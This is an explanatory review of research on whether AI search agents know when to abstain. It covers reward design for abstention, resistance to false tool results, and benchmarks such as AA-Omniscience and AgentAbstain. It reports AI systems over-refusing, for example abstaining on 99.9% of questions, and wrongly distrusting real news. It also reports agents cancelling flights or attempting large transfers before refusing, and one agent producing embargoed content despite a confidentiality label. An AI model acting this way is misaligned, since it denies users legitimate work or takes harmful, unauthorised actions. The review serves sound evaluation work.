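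Fixed rewards failed badly when the model hadn't first learned to search from examples. With a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of questions. Yang, Zeng and Li's analysis of GRPO offers a likely reason. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the size of the abstention reward, so 0.05 pushes the model toward abstaining as strongly as 0.9 would.

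AWA-RL can favor guessing over abstaining when a search fails, because its reward for abstaining depends on how well the model usually does on the question, not on what it found this time. Suppose the model usually answers a question correctly 80% of the time (p = 0.8), but this time its searches fail and leave it with a guess that has a 10% chance of being right. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.04, while guessing earns 0.10 on average.

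The released model also did poorly in a later test. Yang, Zeng and Li removed the passages containing the answers and limited the agent to four searches. It never explicitly refused to answer, and it gave a wrong answer in 27% of attempts. The limit accounts for much of this poor result, since 60% of attempts ended with the agent trying to search a fifth time. Its training had allowed up to 20 turns.

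### Training agents to check

Standard training methods have done little to make agents reject false results. Yang, Song and colleagues trained three open models on search results that were sometimes false. DPO, with resisting a false result as the preferred response, lowered the rate of adopting false answers by at most 4.7 points, from 83.1% to 78.4%. GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, lowered the rate for one model and raised it for two. After SFT on examples of resisting false results, GPT-OSS-20B adopted false results more often (79%, up from 69%), and its accuracy when results were correct fell from 94% to 86%.

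EchoSpec had more success by training the agent to search past the false claims. The researchers built several versions of Wikipedia for each question:

- one with extra copies of the passage that contains the right answer;
- one with copies of a false claim;
- one with copies of the true claim in the same wording;
- one in which they edited the original passage, so that a different answer became correct;
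- one without the passage, where the agent should abstain.

Because the true and false claims share their wording, the agent can't learn to spot the false ones by style. It first learns from examples of searches that continue past the copies. In RL, it then earns a reward of 1 for a right answer after finding the original passage or for a justified abstention, 0.25 for a right answer without the passage, 0 for a needless abstention and −0.1 for a mistake. It also gets a bonus for finding the relevant passages, whatever it answers.

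After this training, eight false copies overturned 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, compared with 59% before. They overturned 39% when the claims came from a language model that hadn't contributed to the training data, and 19% when they came from the one that had. But with eight false copies present, the agent still answered only 17% of all the questions correctly, up from 5.5%. It abstained only slightly more often when the passage was missing (38% of questions) than when it was there (28%). A Llama model trained the same way showed a larger difference (53% and 25%). The penalty of 0.1 is also too small for risky uses, because it favors answering at any confidence above 9% once the agent has found the passage.

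Other methods reward better use of evidence. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents to recognize when they don't yet have enough evidence, and reports more varied searches that find more of the relevant documents. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) addresses agents that guess from memory and then search only to confirm the guess. It rewards steps in which retrieved evidence contributes to the reasoning.

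Instructions help a little, even without training. When Yang, Song and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the models adopted 30% of the altered code results instead of 40%, and 70% of the false search results instead of 75%. Accuracy didn't fall when the results were correct. But repeating a calculation couldn't expose the altered numbers, because the software changed them by the same factor every time. Asking the tool for a sum the model already knew, such as 2 + 2, would have exposed the fault.

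An agent can also be too suspicious of what a tool returns. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced false search answers further, to 68%, but lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94% to 91%. *When Tools Lie* (2026), which tests agents on mathematics, separately measures "false distrust", the rate at which agents flag valid results as wrong.

### True news that looks false

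Distrusting accurate information is a particular risk with recent events. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case at Workloft, a small company whose AI system read a report about a new Anthropic standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory equipment. The report included an odd detail about lasers in a quantum computer, and the system flagged it as probably invented. The company then opened Anthropic's own page and found that the announcement was real and two days old. Earlier, a panel of models at the company had unanimously rejected a real research finding because it was dated after their training data ended. Telling the models the current date stopped those rejections.

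This is one company's account, and it doesn't show how common the error is. But the reasoning behind the error is easy to identify. Suppose a model would remember 95% of major product launches from before its training data ended. It would then be 20 times as likely to have no memory of an invented launch from that period as of a real one, so having no memory of a launch is a good reason to doubt it. The model wouldn't remember any launch from after the data ended, real or invented, so having no memory of one isn't evidence either way.

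To apply this, an agent needs to know today's date and roughly when its knowledge ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them. GPT-4o, for example, denied knowing about any events after its stated cutoff. An agent should therefore treat the cutoff as approximate and open the original source when a surprising report falls near or after it.

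Researchers disagree about whether models defer to new text when they should. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time, which are the facts an agent most needs to update as its memory ages. In Yang, Song and colleagues' newer test, models adopted false search results more often for fast-changing facts (77%) than for permanent ones (60%). The difference nearly disappeared among questions the models could already answer (56% and 54%). The models seem to have deferred more on changing facts because they knew fewer of the answers, not because they recognized that their answers might be outdated.

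Training against false claims can make this worse if the agent's memory is right in every conflict in the training data. EchoSpec guards against that by including edited passages in which the new answer counts as correct. The Qwen agent trained on EchoSpec gave the new answer on 14–17% of those questions, up from 8–10% before training. AutoRefine, a search agent that almost never abstains, gave it on 20–23%. The gap is partly due to the Qwen agent sometimes abstaining when the edited passage contradicted its memory.

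## Testing whether an agent knows its limits

A developer who wants to test whether training has taught an agent its limits has to decide what to count. Suppose two agents run on the same model and get the same 100 questions, without tools. The Guesser answers all of them and gets 60 right. The Abstainer gives the same answers as the Guesser to 50 questions, gets 45 of those right, and says "I don't know" to the other 50. If it had tried those, it would have got 15 right and 35 wrong.

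| Measure | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 40 / 0 | 45 / 5 / 50 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 60% | 90% |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Over-refusal, as a share of the 60 it could get right | 0% | 25% |
| Score, no penalty for mistakes | 60 | 45 |
| Score, penalty 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Score, penalty 3 | −60 | 30 |
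| Score, penalty 9 | −300 | 0 |

The Abstainer gives up 15 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones, so it scores higher than the Guesser once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 15/35, or about 0.43. At a penalty of 9, the Abstainer scores no higher than an agent that never answers.

An agent can raise its accuracy over all questions by guessing instead of abstaining, and its accuracy on answered questions by answering very few. Coverage, the share of questions answered, does not measure whether the answers are right. Together, coverage and accuracy on answered questions give the number of right answers, mistakes and abstentions, so a reader who has both can work out the score for any penalty on mistakes.

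Those counts still don't show whether the agent abstained on the right questions. It helps to measure over-refusal, which is how often the agent abstains on questions it could have answered correctly, but the tester first has to make the agent answer every question. "Over-refusal" also commonly means declining a harmless request because it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests. That result is about safety refusals, so a model could do equally well on it while abstaining on factual questions it could answer correctly.

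An agent that states the same confidence every time can have zero calibration error, and errors on different subjects can cancel out. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence on every question in a test that is half history and half chemistry, and gets 90% of the history and 50% of the chemistry right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but 20 points too cautious about history and 20 points too confident about chemistry.

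Tool productivity, the measure Gul and colleagues used for MASH, gives each right answer one point divided by one plus the number of searches. An agent that never searches and gets 40 of 100 questions right scores 40, while one that searches once per question and gets 75 right scores only 37.5. Searches that end in a wrong answer don't lower the score, because a wrong answer already earns zero. Reporting accuracy and the number of searches separately is safer.

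### Scores that go up when a model refuses

Some tests count every refusal as correct. On such a test, the Abstainer would score 95, the Guesser 60, and an agent that refused everything 100. Much of the apparent gain from Becker and colleagues' rewriting method came from this kind of scoring.

A better rule gives credit for a refusal only if the agent would have got the question wrong. The Abstainer then scores 45 + 35 = 80, the Guesser still scores 60, and an agent that refuses everything scores 40. If an agent has a chance p of being right, answering scores p on average and refusing scores 1 − p. Refusing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.5, the same threshold as with a penalty of 1. That threshold is too low for an agent whose mistakes do serious harm, so this rule can still reward the agent for answering when it should refuse.

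### Frontier models on factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know and whether they recognize what they don't. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention scores zero.

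According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models tested on AA-Omniscience scored above zero, and the leader scored 13. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It is also unlikely to come from models memorizing the test questions. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

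Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. For the Guesser it would be 40/40, or 100%, and for the Abstainer 5/55, or 9%.

Fable 5.2 had the best net score, 67, and got 79% of the questions right. It must therefore have got about 12% wrong, which leaves 9% for partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

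Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Fable 5.2, run at different settings, holds the top three places on net score, and the third of these is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks lower despite its low hallucination rate, so it can't have got more than about 66% of the questions right. A higher penalty might change the order. At a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate could beat that by getting only half the questions right.

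A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A 1% rate means that nearly all of its responses that weren't right were abstentions or partial answers. The rate can also make a model with more knowledge look worse than one with less. A model with 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 29%, about half that of Fable 5.2, even though it gives more wrong answers.

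The developers with the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rates have changed over the year. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. In April 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Now Anthropic leads on accuracy and Google has the lowest hallucination rates.

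A newer model isn't always better at abstaining. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy is slightly lower. If net accuracy means right answers minus wrong ones, Mythos 5.1 added more wrong answers than right ones, which would make it clearly worse for uses where mistakes do serious harm. But Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination.

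Short factual questions also can't detect some kinds of overconfidence. A model could know the answer to every question in AA-Omniscience and still overestimate how new an idea is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems. The account describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was.

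### Questions that nobody can answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question has no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of such questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on.

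Part of the cause may be the right-or-wrong reward that developers often use to train reasoning. Song, Shi and Zhao found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that this reward makes models refuse less. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but still don't abstain. If so, the training has reduced abstention more than it has damaged the internal signal that a problem is unsolvable.

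It isn't clear how far the 2025 result applies to current models. The hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models show that a model can reason and still abstain reliably when it doesn't know a fact, but noticing a false premise is a different skill from noticing a gap in memory. A fair test would compare the same model before and after reasoning training, because released models differ in many other ways. The evidence gives developers good reason to check abstention after reasoning training, but not to assume that the two are incompatible.

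### AgentAbstain

An agent can do harm by abstaining too late. If a user asks it to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, it should check that a window seat is available before cancelling. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this judgment in *AGENTABSTAIN*, using 42 simulated environments with working tools. They used language models to generate 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is doable, and the other differs in one way that makes it wrong to go ahead. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 of them as well designed.

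An agent passes the doable task if it carries out the required actions and its final message matches. It passes the altered task if it refuses or asks for clarification without taking any of those actions. Stopping without an explanation counts as a failure. About half the tasks ask only for information, and a judge model grades those from the final message alone.

The pairs cover eight reasons not to act. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent passes both tasks, and the table shows the average over the 17 models tested.

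| Reason not to act | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| The request leaves out something essential, such as which patient's record to send | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous, such as "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| The requirements contradict each other | 33% |
| The stakes are high and the user may not have considered them | 36% |
| The available tools can't do the job | 67% |
| A necessary tool keeps failing | 56% |
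| The evidence conflicts, such as a calendar that disagrees with the user about a meeting time | 28% |
| A risk comes to light during the task | 55% |

Pairing the tasks exposes an agent that refuses everything. It passes every altered task but none of the doable ones, so its paired accuracy is zero, the same as for an agent that always goes ahead. If the test had contained only the altered tasks, the agent that refused everything would have come first. An agent that ignores the task and decides at random whether to act passes both tasks in at most a quarter of the pairs, which happens when it acts half the time.

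Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Each model attempted each task once, so Liu and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few points. The test predates Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

The two leaders reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the doable tasks and 65.4% of the altered ones, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. These two percentages can't add up to more than 100 for an agent that ignores the task's content, however often it acts, so the amount above 100 measures how well an agent tells the two kinds of task apart. That amount is about 56 for both leaders, so Opus 4.7, though more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro, is no better at telling when caution is needed. It is 35 for Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 91.7% and 43.6%.

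### Whether better agents abstain better

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so making agents more capable won't be enough to make them abstain when they should. For each model, they measured the correlation between passing the doable task in a pair and passing the altered one. It averaged −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always go together.

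As Liu and colleagues point out, the test checks only whether the agent went ahead with the required actions, not how well it did the doable task. An agent that is quick to act will pass more doable tasks and fail more altered ones, which lowers the correlation even if greater ability helps with both. The result shows that readiness to act doesn't predict knowing when to stop, but it doesn't show that knowing when to stop is independent of ability.

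Greater general ability probably helps a model score well, but a developer can't rely on it, because results across models are mixed. Among the Claude models, paired accuracy rose with general ability, from 49.7% for Haiku 4.5 to 53.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 59.4% for Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did far better than Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 39.7%. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than the older V3.2 (36.9% against 41.4%). GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5 (52.5% against 49.6%) only because it passed more of the doable tasks. When it had passed the doable task in a pair, GPT-5.5 abstained correctly on the altered one 59.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5.

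AgentAbstain also leaves out most of the reasons one model should abstain when another shouldn't. If a request doesn't name the patient, for example, the name is missing for every agent, however much it knows. An agent can therefore do well by noticing problems with the task, without knowing what it can answer from memory.

### How agents fail to stop

On the altered tasks, the agents abstained properly 59.9% of the time. In 19.7% of attempts, they went ahead without refusing, and in 17.8% they took no harmful action but didn't clearly refuse, which leaves the user unsure what happened. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted first and refused afterward. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

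When a problem came to light only through tool use, 74% of failures happened after a tool had already returned the evidence. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content anyway. More searching wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent already had the information it needed but didn't act on it.

The agents were no more careful when an altered task involved changing something than when it only asked for information. They refused 63% of the first kind and 62% of the second. Under the threshold rule, an agent should require more certainty before doing something it can't undo. Wang, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that telling models the penalty for a wrong answer didn't make them more careful.

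### A test for a deployed agent

Public tests can't show whether an agent suits a particular job, because its users, its tools and the cost of its mistakes will be different. A developer can test for that with a few hundred tasks similar to the ones the agent will do:

1. Run each task several times without tools and require an answer. Use the same model and settings as in deployment, including any thinking before the answer. This estimates what the agent can do unaided.
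2. Run the tasks again with working tools and let the agent choose. Count the calls it didn't need and the ones it needed but didn't make.
3. Break the tools. Have some return error messages, some return plausible wrong results and some return relevant text without the answer. Include correct results that contradict what the model remembers, so that an agent can't pass by distrusting everything.
4. Give every task a twin with one change that makes it impossible or unwise. Mix the twins in with the originals, and count a pass only when the agent handles both correctly.
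5. Repeat the test on subjects and tools that weren't in the agent's training, including events from after its training data ended.
6. State a penalty for mistakes in the instructions and try several values, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9. The agent should abstain more often as the penalty rises.

The total number of tool calls is of little use in the second step. Suppose an agent needs a tool on 40 of 100 tasks and calls one on 50. If it chose at random, it would cover about 20 of the 40. If it covers 30, it is choosing better than chance, though it has also made 20 needless calls and missed 10 necessary ones. Counting needless and missed calls separately also lets the developer check a simpler design, in which the agent calls the tool on every task. If that gives better results at an acceptable cost, there is no reason to let the agent choose.

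For tasks that change something, the developer should check the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message. Otherwise, an agent that sends a payment and then declines in its final message to send it could pass as having abstained.

Half the tasks in a paired test are ones the agent shouldn't do, but in real use the share may be much lower. Suppose an agent stops on 80% of the tasks it shouldn't do and refuses 10% of the ones it should. If only 20 of every 1,000 real tasks are unsafe or impossible, it will stop on 16 of those and needlessly refuse 98 of the other 980. The developer should reweight the results to match real use before deciding whether the agent is too cautious.

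Detecting rare failures takes a larger test. In AgentAbstain, agents act first and refuse afterward in an average of 2.6% of attempts. At that rate, a test with 20 attempts has a 59% chance of missing the problem, and one with 100 attempts has a 7% chance. Even if none of the 100 attempts fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which may be acceptable for an agent that looks up birthdays but not for one that moves money.
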